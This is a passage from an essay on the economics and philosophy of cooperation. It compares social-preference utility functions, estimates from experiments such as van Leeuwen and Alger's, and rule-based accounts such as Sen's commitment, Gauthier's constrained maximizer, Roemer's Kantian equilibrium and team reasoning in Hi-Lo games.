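| Linear altruism | Nothing | w > 2/3 | w > 1/4 |
| Fehr–Schmidt | Nothing | β > 0.4 | Never |
| Charness–Rabin, without reciprocity | Nothing | ρ > 0.4 | σ > 0.2 |
| Rabin 1993 | Intentions and beliefs about beliefs | Payoffs are under a quarter of their size here | Never |
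| *Homo moralis* (simultaneous game) | What would happen if the other acted alike | κ > 1/2 | κ > 1/3 |

With all five formulas, a player who moves without seeing the other's choice also needs a belief about that choice. Only Rabin's formula makes the value of a known outcome depend on beliefs.

### Does giving fit any utility function?

All these formulas assume that a person's choices maximize something. James Andreoni and John Miller tested that assumption in 2002 without first choosing a formula. They asked people to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous other person, and they varied the number of tokens and what a token was worth to each side, so the price of giving also varied.

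Suppose Rose has 60 tokens, each worth 1 point to her or 2 to Colin. She keeps 50, so she gets 50 points and he gets 20. Next she has 60 tokens, each worth 2 points to her or 1 to him, and she keeps only 10, so she gets 20 points and he gets 50. Each time, she could have had the division she chose the other time, with tokens to spare. No utility function that increases with both payoffs can produce this pair of choices. The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out such reversals, including longer chains of them. Sydney Afriat proved that when someone's choices satisfy this axiom, some well-behaved utility function fits them all.

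Over 98% of Andreoni and Miller's participants made choices that fit a utility function, either exactly or closely enough that a small error could explain the difference. These utility functions varied a lot. Nearly half the participants were closest to pure selfishness, just under a third to equalizing the payoffs, and the rest to maximizing the total payoff.

The result shows that people's concern for others can be as consistent as their preferences for food. But as with the slider test, participants could have chosen consistently by following a simple rule. The result also doesn't show that the same function applies with another partner or in another game, because the recipients were anonymous and could do nothing in return. Some data are less consistent. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2024) point out in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* that Raymond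 Fisman, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits judged 26.3% of the people in their own 2007 giving experiment too erratic for any utility function to describe.

### Estimating the weights

Economists use structural estimation to measure envy, guilt and Kantian morality. They assume a utility function and a model of how people choose, then find the weights that make the observed choices most likely. Giving experiments like Andreoni and Miller's can't do this for *Homo moralis*. In a 2021 draft of their paper, van Leeuwen and Alger considered a game in which both players are equally likely to be the giver and the experimenter multiplies the gift. If gifts double in value, an altruist gives everything when w is above 1/2 and nothing when it is below, and *Homo moralis* does the same with κ, so choices in this game can't distinguish the two.

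Van Leeuwen and Alger therefore had 136 people at Tilburg University play 18 games in which one player moves after the other: six sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas, six small ultimatum games and six trust games. In a trust game, the first player decides whether to invest, and the second can then share the proceeds or keep most of them. Each participant said what they would do in both roles and what they thought others would do. The experimenters paid them for the result of one game and for the accuracy of one of their beliefs about others' choices in another game.

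One pair of trust games shows how the design separates the motives. If the first player doesn't invest, both get 30. If she invests and the second player keeps the proceeds, she gets 10 and he gets 90. If he shares, each gets 50 in one version and 70 in the other. Suppose Rose moves first and is sure that Colin will keep the proceeds. If she is altruistic or inequity-averse, she shouldn't care whether sharing would have paid 50 or 70, because she expects neither. If she is *Homo moralis* and would share in Colin's place, she does care, because she imagines both players using her strategy. With no envy and a κ of 0.25, she invests only in the 70-point version.

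The estimated function combined Fehr and Schmidt's envy and guilt with the Kantian term:

Economists can write concern for others into a utility function as U = (1 − κ) × (own payoff) − α × (other's lead) − β × (own lead) + κ × (own payoff if both used this strategy). A lead is the amount by which one player's payoff exceeds the other's. The weights α and β set how much utility changes with the other player's lead and with the player's own lead. The weight κ sets how much the player values the payoff it would get if both players used its strategy, relative to the payoff it actually gets.

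People don't always choose the option with the highest utility, so van Leeuwen and Alger made the probability of each strategy proportional to exp(U/λ), where U is the strategy's utility and a larger λ means noisier choices. When they fitted one set of parameters to all participants, λ was 7.19. At that value, people would choose a strategy about 2.7 times as often as another if its utility were 7.19 points higher.

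They based their main results on 112 participants. For the other 24, at least one estimated weight was implausibly large (above 2 or below −2), which suggests either very noisy choices or, as van Leeuwen and Alger note, a decision rule that the function doesn't include. They then divided the 112 into two or three types with separate weights, letting the data determine each type's weights and share. (Researchers have since fitted the same function to the language model GPT-4o.)

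| | Share of people | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) | Kantian concern (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone as one type | 100% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Two types | 62% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| | 38% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Three types | 48% | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| | 17% | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| | 36% | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

A representative agent with the average weights is a poor guide to the group. In our matrix, those weights make defecting against a cooperator worth 3.4 and cooperating worth 3, so the agent defects. For the larger of the two types, which makes up 62% of the group, defecting is worth only 2.85, so that type cooperates. Both the representative agent and the larger type defect against a defector.

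Van Leeuwen and Alger found no purely selfish type, but the 38% of subjects in one type behaved much as selfish people would. In the sequential dilemmas, they defected throughout in 84% of their choices. The other 62% of subjects defected throughout in 40% of their choices and used the full conditional strategy of cooperating first and then matching in 30%.

The Kantian concern is similar in every type, so it looks like a basic part of how people choose, but the evidence for it is weaker for individuals. When van Leeuwen and Alger looked for the simplest adequate function for each participant, that function included guilt for 69% of them and the Kantian term for 19%. Pure selfishness best described another 19%, perhaps because 18 games are too few to detect a small concern for others in one person.

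The estimates also depend on assumptions about people's attitudes to risk. The main analysis assumed that people are indifferent to risk, although a lottery test classed 83% of participants as risk-averse. When van Leeuwen and Alger assumed a common form of risk aversion instead, the function fitted better, the average Kantian weight doubled to 0.20, and average guilt fell to about zero. A person who proposes an even split in the ultimatum game may be avoiding an unfair advantage or the risk of rejection, and the estimate of β depends on which motive we assume.

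With reciprocity added, 42% of people in the two-type version seemed to mind being behind less after the other player had misbehaved, and to feel less guilt about being ahead after the other player had been kind. This is the opposite of reciprocity, though the pattern was weaker when the analysis allowed for risk aversion. The reciprocity terms improved the fit, but weights with the wrong sign are hard to interpret as a motive.

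### Six functions compared

*Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma* (Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues, 2020) compares six utility functions using a single game. A player received 50 for defecting against a cooperator, 30 if both cooperated, 10 if both defected, and 5 for cooperating against a defector. Each of 96 students in Zurich chose a first move and a reply to each possible move by the other player, and estimated how often others would cooperate in reply. As second movers, 38% cooperated only if the first mover did, 47% always defected, 9% always cooperated, and 6% did the opposite of the first mover.

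Linear altruism can't explain the conditional cooperators. With these payoffs, Rose returns cooperation only if w is at least 4/5 and defects against a defector only if w is at most 1/8, so no single value of w produces both behaviors.

Miettinen and colleagues first counted how many people each function could fit, allowing different weights for each of the eight possible combinations of choices. Because a function that permits any behavior would fit everyone, they also calculated a second score, the share of people fitted minus the share of possible results that the function allows. For this score they used only four groups, one for each pattern of replies. Their third comparison used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which falls as a function makes the observed choices more likely and rises with each free weight, so a lower BIC is better.

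| Function | Free weights | People fitted (eight groups) | Fit minus permissiveness (four groups) | BIC (four groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0 | 28% | 0.16 | 316 |
| Linear altruism | 1 | 44% | 0.02 | 323 |
| Fehr–Schmidt | 2 | 60% | 0.28 | 263 |
| Charness–Rabin | 2 | 82% | 0.26 | 208 |
| Charness–Rabin with reciprocity | 3 | 83% | 0.26 | 218 |
| *Homo moralis* | 1 | 83% | 0.33 | 289 |

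*Homo moralis* ranks first on one score and fourth on another. When Miettinen and colleagues gave all 96 people the same weights, Fehr and Schmidt's function had the best BIC, and the best-fitting altruistic and Kantian weights were both zero. Only self-interest and linear altruism clearly fit poorly. The high percentages are also weaker evidence than they seem, because each group consists of people who had already made the same choices, and its weights were then fitted to those choices, so the function describes their behavior without predicting it.

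How well inequity aversion fits the data depends heavily on people's beliefs about others. If everyone's beliefs were correct, inequity-averse people should be less willing than selfish people to cooperate first, because they suffer more when exploited. But 92% of the conditional cooperators cooperated first, compared with 29% of those who always defected in reply. The conditional cooperators expected 67% of others to return cooperation, while the defectors expected 35%. The true figure was 47%, so each group overestimated how many others would act as it did. Once the analysis used these beliefs, inequity aversion could account for the difference in first moves.

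### Do the weights carry over to another game?

If α and β describe a person, the values estimated from one game should predict her behavior in others. In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt proposed a single distribution of these weights, based largely on ultimatum games, and used that same distribution to explain why people behave selfishly in some markets but punish free riders in experiments with a shared pool of money. They assumed that 30% of people have a β of 0, 30% have a β of 0.25, and 40% have a β of 0.6. In our matrix, only the last group would return cooperation.

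Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used this work as a case study of low standards in the field. They objected mainly that weights chosen to fit one game often predict another poorly, so a single distribution was less successful across many games than it seemed. Fehr and Schmidt (2010), in *On inequity aversion*, replied that the criticism was unfounded. Eckel and Gintis (2010) also defended inequity aversion, citing many other experiments that supported it. In a rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked said that neither pair had disputed any of their factual claims.

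Part of the dispute was over the purpose of the 1999 numbers. Rough numbers are enough to show that one plausible mix of selfish and fair-minded people can produce selfish results in a market and cooperative ones in a group. But if the numbers are measurements to be carried from one game to another, they have to predict new results, and the critics were right to ask for such predictions.

Later evidence supports the critics more about individuals than about groups. When the same people played an ultimatum game, a dictator game (in which one person alone decides how to divide the money), a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma and a public-good game, inequity aversion predicted the overall pattern fairly well but individuals' choices less well. The motives it seemed to capture in different games were only weakly related within the same person, which agrees with the modest correlation between games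 mentioned in the previous section.

Van Leeuwen and Alger's data allow a more direct test. They estimated each person's weights from 17 games and predicted that person's strategy in the eighteenth. Random guessing would be right 20.8% of the time and self-interest was right 48.8% of the time. Envy and guilt raised the figure to 55.2%, and adding the Kantian term raised it only to 55.5%. Envy, guilt and reciprocity together reached 59.1%, despite the odd signs on some of the reciprocity weights. (With risk aversion, the Kantian term did improve the predictions substantially when the analysis used one or two types.)

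So the weights help predict a person's choices beyond those used to estimate them, though most of the predictive success comes from self-interest. The test is also fairly easy, because the 17 games always included five of the same kind as the eighteenth, with different payoffs. A person who followed a separate habit in each kind of game could therefore have looked almost as predictable as one with stable weights.

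## What would it mean to cooperate by following a rule?

In every formula in the previous section, agents cooperate to maximize something. But people also cooperate because they promised to, because it is their turn, or because they think everyone should. Some philosophers and economists argue that reasons like these don't act as another weight in a utility function.

### Sympathy and commitment

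In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguished two ways of caring about others. He used "sympathy" to mean that another person's welfare affects one's own. If hearing about torture makes Rose ill, she has a personal stake in stopping it. If she feels no worse herself but acts against torture because she thinks it is wrong, Sen called that "commitment."

Sen illustrated the difference with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and complains when the second takes the large apple. The second boy asks which one the first would have taken. "The small one," says the first, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. Sen pointed out that this reply works only if the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy. If he would have done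 so out of politeness, he has lost something, even though he got the apple he would have picked.

Sympathy fits easily into a transformed payoff matrix, because the other person's gain becomes partly one's own. But with commitment, the numbers that predict the boy's choice no longer measure how well off he is. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes Sen as saying that a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, only one of which is personal welfare.

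The standard reply is that a committed person just has further preferences. If the boy takes the small apple, he must prefer being polite to having more apple. An article in the *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005) puts the objection more generally: even an extreme altruist can't pursue other people's goals without making them her own.

Sen answered that the reply is true only by definition. If "preference" means whatever a person chooses, then anyone who chooses consistently is maximizing her preferences, and no consistent behavior could count against the claim. He called this "definitional egoism". He also argued that the reply leaves out part of how people behave. *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (Sen 2005) holds that people can follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those goals include concern for others. The symposium article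 defends Sen by arguing that some goals belong to a group and not to any one member, an idea close to team reasoning.

Sen's first answer shows that the reply is empty, but not that it is false. His later example of a polite guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake is more useful for experiments. She takes the medium slice when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small slice if the large one is gone. No fixed ranking of slices fits both choices, even though she follows a simple rule perfectly.

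### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier defended a rule for people with ordinary, self-interested preferences. A straightforward maximizer always chooses her best response. Gauthier's constrained maximizer instead cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. She still prefers 5 points to 3, but she does not defect against a fellow cooperator to get the 5.

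Gauthier argued that this disposition can pay, because people can partly see what kind of person they are dealing with. Suppose a share *r* of the population are constrained maximizers. Two of them recognize each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, she mistakes him for a cooperator with probability *q*, and he exploits her. With the payoffs used so far (5, 3, 1 and 0), the average payoffs are

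constrained maximizer: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q,

straightforward maximizer: 1 + 4rq.

Everyone starts from the 1 point for mutual defection. Cooperation between two constrained maximizers adds 2 points each, being exploited subtracts 1, and exploiting someone adds 4. If half the population is constrained, with *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, constrained maximizers average 1.7 points and straightforward maximizers average 1.4. If *q* rises to 0.4, the averages become 1.6 and 1.8, and the argument for constraint fails. The argument therefore depends on how well people can tell who is constrained.

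Even when Rose benefits from having the disposition, she would still gain 2 points by defecting once she knows that Colin has cooperated. Gauthier held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Critics, including Derek Parfit, replied that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. Whichever side is right, Gauthier's constrained maximizer cooperates when her own preferences favor defecting, even though her concern for Colin is zero.

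In *No-harm principle, rationality, and Pareto optimality in games*, Hargreaves Heap and Ismail (2022) use a different constraint, based on John Stuart Mill's principle that freedom doesn't extend to harming others. Their players start from a given outcome, such as mutual defection, and take turns to stay there, move or pass. In a two-player game, an outcome takes effect once both players choose to stay at it. If Rose switches from mutual defection to cooperating, Colin would like to stay and collect 5, but the rule forbids it because Rose would get 0 instead of the 1 she started with. He can still move to mutual cooperation, where both players stay because they prefer 3 to 1. Maximizing within a rule can therefore produce cooperation, but this game allows provisional moves, which an ordinary one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't.

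### Kantian equilibrium

The economist John Roemer also keeps people's preferences the same and changes how they use them. *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism* (Roemer, 2019) compares Nash and Kantian reasoning. At a Nash equilibrium, Rose asks whether she would gain by changing her own action while Colin's stays the same. A Kantian asks what she would like both of them to do.

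In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a Kantian Rose considers only the outcomes in which both players act alike. She gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so she cooperates. If Colin reasons the same way, both get 3. Rose gives no weight to Colin's payoff, and she ignores the temptation payoff of 5 because she could get it only by defecting while Colin cooperates.

The temptation payoff does matter if players can leave their choice to chance. If both cooperate with probability *p*, Rose's average payoff is

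3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)².

This is highest when *p* is 1, so she still always cooperates. If the temptation payoff is 9, the best shared probability is 0.7, which gives each player 3.45 on average. That is more than the 3 each would get by always cooperating, because one of them sometimes collects the 9.

Maximizing the joint payoff would also give a cooperation probability of 0.7. Roemer accepts that the two accounts give the same result whenever the players' positions are identical, but he doubts that people who cooperate are trying to maximize the joint payoff, and suggests testing this experimentally. Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026), in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, discuss a third candidate, Berge equilibrium, in which the other players' actions give each player the highest payoff possible, given that player's own action. They describe it and Kantian equilibrium as observationally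 equivalent in social dilemmas. This holds for our original matrix, but with a temptation payoff of 9, a person who always does what is best for her partner cooperates every time, while a Kantian who can randomize cooperates 70% of the time.

Roemer thinks people ask the Kantian question when experience or culture gives them reason to trust that others will too. He doesn't claim that it is rational to ask it when dealing with a complete stranger. Some people are conditional Kantians who, for example, recycle only if a large enough fraction of their community does.

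The utility function of *Homo moralis*, described in the previous section, weighs the answer to a similar question against her actual payoff. If the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 9, the Kantian weight she needs to cooperate with a cooperator rises from 1/2 to 3/4, so with a weight of 0.6 she would switch to defecting. A Kantian who chooses between simply cooperating and simply defecting would not switch, because she compares 3 with 1 in both cases. Changing the temptation payoff can therefore distinguish the rule from most versions of the utility function.

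Behavior can't show whether agents have changed utilities or follow a decision rule when the Kantian weight is 1. In *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games*, Salonia (2025) proves that when both players have the same actions, Roemer's simplest equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium between two people with a Kantian weight of 1, who value only what would happen if both acted alike. Salonia concludes that Roemer's "optimization protocol" is unnecessary, because no observation could show that two people have the same preferences but optimize differently.

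However, the preferences Salonia uses are not about payoffs. In one of his examples, two players each choose left, middle or right. Both get 1 if both choose left, or if one chooses middle and the other right, and otherwise both get nothing. A Kantian Rose chooses left, the only action that gives both players 1 if both choose it. If she thinks Colin is equally likely to choose left or middle, left gives her an even chance of 1 and middle gives her nothing. If she thinks he is equally likely to choose middle or right, left gives her nothing and middle gives her an even chance of 1, but she still chooses left. She therefore prefers the even chance to nothing in the first case and nothing to the even chance in the second, and no ranking of payoffs is consistent with both preferences. Salonia has her rank actions instead, so she does not fit the changed-utility account as defined at the start.

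### What counts as doing the same?

People in different positions may disagree about what everyone should do. A skilled fisher and an unskilled one, for example, would disagree about how many hours everyone should fish. Roemer (2010), in *Kantian Equilibrium*, therefore compares changes instead of actions. A fisher considering fishing 5% longer asks whether she would like everyone to fish 5% longer. In a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, nobody would like everyone to scale their actions up or down by the same factor.

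On a shared lake where each person keeps her own catch, Roemer proves that any such equilibrium in which everyone fishes is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other arrangement could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Among hunters who divide their catch equally, considering what would happen if everyone scaled their hours by the same factor does not achieve efficiency, but considering what would happen if everyone changed their hours by the same amount does. For example, a hunter who wants a two-hour nap asks how she would like it if everyone took one. Roemer considers the simple question natural but concedes that the scaling and adding versions are not.

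Efficient cooperation can still leave someone worse off than self-interested play would. *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Grillo, 2026) gives an example in which Rose has an income of 1 and Colin has 3. Each can contribute to a public good, and each person's payoff is the total contributed multiplied by the money that person keeps. At the Nash equilibrium, Rose contributes nothing and Colin contributes 1.5, for payoffs of 1.5 and 2.25. At the Kantian equilibrium, each contributes half their income, for payoffs of 1 and 3. If both scaled these contributions by a factor λ, Rose would get 2λ(1 − 0.5λ), which is highest at λ = 1, and Colin's payoff is also highest there. Rose therefore has no reason to want both contributions scaled up or down, even though she gets less than at the Nash equilibrium.

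To fix this, Grillo counts actions as alike if they give both people the same gain over the Nash equilibrium. Rose would then contribute about 0.19 and Colin 1.81, and each would gain 0.125. This guarantees that everyone benefits, but it requires comparing one person's utility with another's, which the original rule did not.

The Kantian result also depends on which quantity people imagine scaling. *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) describes two countries that can pay to cut emissions, where cuts are cheaper for the first. Each country's payoff is the total cut minus its own spending. "Doing the same" could mean changing either cuts or spending by the same percentage.

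| What each country considers | Cuts (first, second) | Spending (first, second) | Payoffs (first, second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing its own action (Nash) | 1.61, 0.69 | 0.80, 0.50 | 1.50, 1.80 |
| Scaling everyone's cuts | 2.15, 1.56 | 1.52, 1.88 | 2.19, 1.83 |
| Scaling everyone's spending | 2.23, 1.46 | 1.66, 1.66 | 2.03, 2.03 |

Both Kantian versions give each country more than the Nash equilibrium does, but the second country gains only 0.03 from one and 0.23 from the other. The choice of scale wouldn't matter if spending rose with the square of the cut in both countries. Doubling everyone's cuts would then quadruple everyone's spending, so both versions would give the same result. The choice also doesn't matter when identical players all do the same thing.

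The starting point matters even more than the scale. *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) proves that, in a broad class of social dilemmas, any efficient outcome in which everyone contributes can be a Kantian equilibrium if we set suitable minimum contributions and scale only what people contribute beyond them. In Grillo's example, if Colin has to contribute at least 1.54, then scaling Rose's 0.19 together with the 0.27 Colin contributes above that minimum makes Grillo's equal-gain outcome a Kantian equilibrium. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail report a similar result for their no-harm rule, which can support any efficient outcome from some starting point.

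Sloev and Lianos see this as an advantage, since a society can choose the fair outcome it wants and reach it by Kantian reasoning. But it is a problem for anyone trying to explain behavior, because an investigator who can choose the scale and the starting point after seeing the results can make the rule fit nearly any efficient outcome, much as one who can rewrite Rose's utility can make it fit her choices. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, also points out that in general games with a finite list of actions, Kantian equilibria can be computationally intractable to find, and players who fail to coordinate on one can lose a lot.

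Kantians also face Gauthier's problem of recognition. In *Evolutionary Stability of Kantian Optimization*, Kantians do better than Nash players if they can identify whom they are playing against. Otherwise, natural selection favors the Nash players. In *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (2026), Kantians who meet a Nash player can sometimes avoid exploitation without switching to self-interested reasoning, depending on the starting point from which they imagine everyone changing their actions.

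### Do people obey pointless rules?

None of this theory shows that people actually follow rules. In a 2016 study, Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov tested whether they do. Participants read that the rule was to wait for green, then each moved a figure across a screen past five red traffic lights. They started with €8 and lost €0.08 every second. Each light took five seconds to change, so obeying the rule at all five cost about €2. Nobody punished participants who walked through a red light, and waiting did not benefit the other participants.

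The same people then played several economic games. Without telling them, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov sorted them into groups of rule-followers, who had waited longer, and groups of rule-breakers, who had waited less. In a repeated public-good game, where people contribute to a shared fund that benefits the whole group, the rule-followers kept up their contributions better than the rule-breakers. They also gave more in dictator games and returned more in trust games.

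An outcome-based utility can't explain the waiting, which costs the participant money and leaves the other participants' payoffs unchanged. The link between waiting and behavior in the games suggests that some people cooperate because they think a norm requires it. But participants may have both waited and shared because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov themselves describe the behavior with a utility function, in which a person loses utility by departing from a norm and people differ in how much they lose. Sen's critics would count following the norm as just another preference.

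In experiments with 14,034 participants, published in 2025, Simon Gächter, Lucas Molleman and Daniele Nosenzo studied why people obey rules. They used an arbitrary traffic-light rule that was costly to obey. Between 55% and 70% of participants obeyed it, although they were alone and anonymous and breaking it hurt no one. Gächter and colleagues consider four possible reasons for following a rule: respect for rules as such, rewards and punishments, other people's expectations, and concern for those whom a violation would harm. The basic task had no punishments and no victims, which leaves respect and expectations. Participants tended to expect others to obey and to regard obeying as appropriate. So apparently pure respect for a rule may partly depend on what people believe others do and approve of, as conditional cooperation does.

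### Same payoffs, different words

If people care only about who gets what, the wording of a choice and the options they reject shouldn't affect what they choose. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews experiments in which both affected people's choices.

In one of them, by John List (2007), the person deciding had $10 and the recipient had $5. When people could only give between $0 and $5, about 70% gave something, and many gave $2.50. In another version, where they could also take $1 from the recipient, the peak at $2.50 disappeared and giving nothing became the most common choice, although only 20% took the dollar.

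No outcome-based utility can explain this. Suppose Rose prefers giving $2.50, which leaves both people with $7.50, to giving nothing, which leaves her with $10 and the recipient with $5. If she can also take a dollar, leaving her with $11 and the recipient with $4, she might do that, but her ranking of the two old options can't change, because their payoffs are the same as before. Yet some people seem to have moved from giving to keeping. A rule such as "don't do the meanest thing available" would explain the change, because giving nothing is the meanest option only when Rose can't take a dollar. The guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake follows the same pattern.

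Other people avoid the choice altogether. Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes (2006) found that some people would leave a $10 dictator game with $9, in which case the recipient got nothing and never heard about the game. By playing, they could have kept all $10, or kept $9 and given the recipient $1. None of the outcome-based formulas in the previous section makes leaving the best choice.

A game's name can also affect how often people cooperate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment by Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004), about two-thirds of participants cooperated when the experimenters called the game the "Community Game", and about one-third when they called it the "Wall Street Game". This result alone doesn't refute outcome-based utilities, because the name may change what people expect of each other. An inequity-averse person with fixed weights should cooperate more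 often if the word "community" leads her to expect the other player to cooperate.

Expectations about the other players can't explain people's choices in the trade-off game, because only one person acts. That person chooses between an equal division among three people and an unequal one with a larger total. Capraro and colleagues report that people chose the larger total more often when it was labelled "more generous", and the equal division more often when it was labelled "more fair". Not every change of wording has a reliable effect. For example, some studies found that people are more generous when a dictator game starts with the recipient holding the money, but others did not.

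Capraro and colleagues propose a utility function that includes the words used to describe the actions. They also point out that changing the decision rule is not enough to explain these results. A person who minimizes her regret or maximizes her worst payoff will ignore labels if she looks only at payoffs, and so will a Kantian comparing a payoff of 3 with a payoff of 1. The evidence therefore supports only rules that refer to kinds of action, such as "don't cheat" or "do the fair thing". A utility function that attaches a value to those descriptions can fit the evidence equally well.

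### Is some cooperation just confusion?

Both accounts assume that people who cooperate do so intentionally. The biologists Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West argue that many participants in public-goods games misunderstand how to make the most money, and that they contribute less as they learn.

In such a game, each of four players might have 40 coins and get back 0.4 coins for every coin that anyone contributes. Each coin a player contributes costs her a net 0.6 coins and returns 1.6 to the group. In a 2013 study, Burton-Chellew and West told some participants nothing about other players. These participants believed they were putting coins into a "black box" that returned coins according to a mathematical formula. They contributed about as much as people who knew they were in a group. When the experimenters made the benefits to others more obvious, contributions fell.

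In 2016, Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and West had people play a public-good game with computers, which gain nothing from a contribution. People still divided into conditional cooperators and free riders, and those who misunderstood the game cooperated more. In 2021, Burton-Chellew and West compared 237 published public-good games and found that contributions fell faster when players' own contributions had more influence on their earnings. They had predicted this, because players in those games can more easily learn that contributing loses them money.

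James Andreoni had already tried to separate kindness from confusion in 1995. He paid some participants according to their rank within the group, so that they could not all gain by cooperating, and treated any remaining contributions as confusion. He concluded that about half of the cooperation in the ordinary game came from people who understood how to free ride and chose not to. Defenders of social preferences also pointed to the "restart effect", in which contributions jump back up when experimenters unexpectedly restart the game. They argued that people who had learned that contributing loses money should not suddenly forget it. Burton-Chellew replied in 2022 that the jump disappears when players can't see each other's contributions, which suggests that players had been contributing to influence the rest of the group.

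Confusion is a less plausible explanation when the choice is simple. As Capraro and colleagues note, anyone can see that keeping all the money in a dictator game pays best, so limited reasoning ability can't explain why so many people give. It also can't explain the conditional cooperators in Miettinen and colleagues' sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, who only had to compare two payoffs when they moved second.

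Habit could also explain the result of the computer experiment. A person used to matching what others contribute may go on matching when the "others" are computers, without any false belief about which choice earns the most. The link between misunderstanding and cooperation suggests that habit doesn't explain all of the cooperation, but it doesn't rule out habit among those who understood the game.

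## Can a change of payoffs reproduce every form of cooperation?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, changed utilities and decision rules can both lead to cooperation. Supporters of team reasoning, in which a person asks "what should we do?" and does her part in the best joint plan, argue that changed utilities aren't enough. Their example is a simpler game in which the two players want exactly the same thing and only have to make the same choice.

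| | Colin chooses High | Colin chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| Rose chooses High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Rose chooses Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) credits the economist Thomas Schelling with introducing the game and Michael Bacharach with naming it Hi-Lo. *Collective rationality in interactive decisions* (Colman, Pulford and Rose, 2008) describes a football version. One player can pass left or right, a teammate can run left or right to meet the ball, and they are more likely to score on the left.

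Almost everyone chooses High in experiments, yet standard game theory gives them no reason to. Both choosing High and both choosing Low are Nash equilibria, because a player who switches alone gets nothing. Rose expects to do better with High only if she thinks Colin has more than a one-in-three chance of choosing it, and Colin needs the same belief about her. Perfectly rational players can't solve this problem by guessing. Suppose Rose thinks Colin has a 75% chance of choosing High. Colman and colleagues argue that if this gave her a good reason to choose High, a rational Colin would work that out and choose High for certain, so her 75% estimate would be wrong.

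That argument applies only to players who are perfectly rational and know this about each other. An ordinary person who expects Colin to choose High maximizes her own payoff by choosing it too. People's success in Hi-Lo therefore doesn't refute the changed-utility account, but it does show that the payoffs alone don't settle what to do.

### What the usual transformations do to Hi-Lo

The table applies some of the earlier transformations to Rose's payoffs.

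| What Rose maximizes | Both High | Different choices | Both Low | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 2 | 0 | 1 | Two equilibria |
| Other's payoff | 2 | 0 | 1 | Two equilibria |
| Joint payoff | 4 | 0 | 2 | Two equilibria |
| Fehr–Schmidt | 2 | 0 | 1 | Two equilibria |
| Relative payoff | 0 | 0 | 0 | Indifferent |
| Smallest difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | Indifferent |

Rose and Colin always get the same payoff, so she has no inequality to dislike, and caring about his payoff only multiplies her own by a constant. With Van Lange's three weights, each outcome is worth (w₁ + w₂) times her payoff. If that sum is positive, both equilibria remain. If it is zero, she is indifferent, and if it is negative, she prefers that they fail to match.

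Rabin's kindness formula doesn't rule out both players choosing Low either. When both choose Low, Colin's only alternative is worse for both of them, and Rabin leaves such options out when he calculates the midpoint. Colin's kindness is therefore zero, so Rose still gets 1 from Low and 0 from High.

*Homo moralis* is an exception. If Colin chooses Low, she values Low at 1 and High at 2κ, because she gives weight κ to the 2 points she would get if he also chose High. So if κ is above 1/2, she chooses High whatever Colin does. But van Leeuwen and Alger's estimates of κ in people were mostly around 0.1, far below that threshold.

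The same difficulty arises in some Prisoner's Dilemmas. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) gives an example in which the temptation payoff is 10, the reward 8, the punishment 6 and the sucker's payoff 0. If both players maximize the average of their payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth 8 to each, mutual defection 6, and an outcome where only one cooperates 5. Rose should then cooperate if the other player cooperates and defect if the other player defects, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

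Gold and Colman are mistaken in saying that averaging also turns the dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 into a Hi-Lo game. The averages are 3 for mutual cooperation, 2.5 when only one player cooperates and 1 for mutual defection, which makes cooperation dominant. If players care about their joint payoff, mutual defection remains an equilibrium only when two defectors together earn at least as much as a defector and a cooperator do.

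Giving each player the pair's total payoff also leaves two equilibria in the stag hunt, which *Team reasoning and cooperation* (Gold, 2014) discusses alongside the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. Suppose half a stag is worth 3 and a rabbit is worth 1. The pair gets 6 if both hunt the stag, 2 if both hunt rabbits, and 1 if only one hunts the stag. If Colin is hunting rabbits, Rose still does best for the pair by hunting rabbits too.

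### How team reasoning selects High

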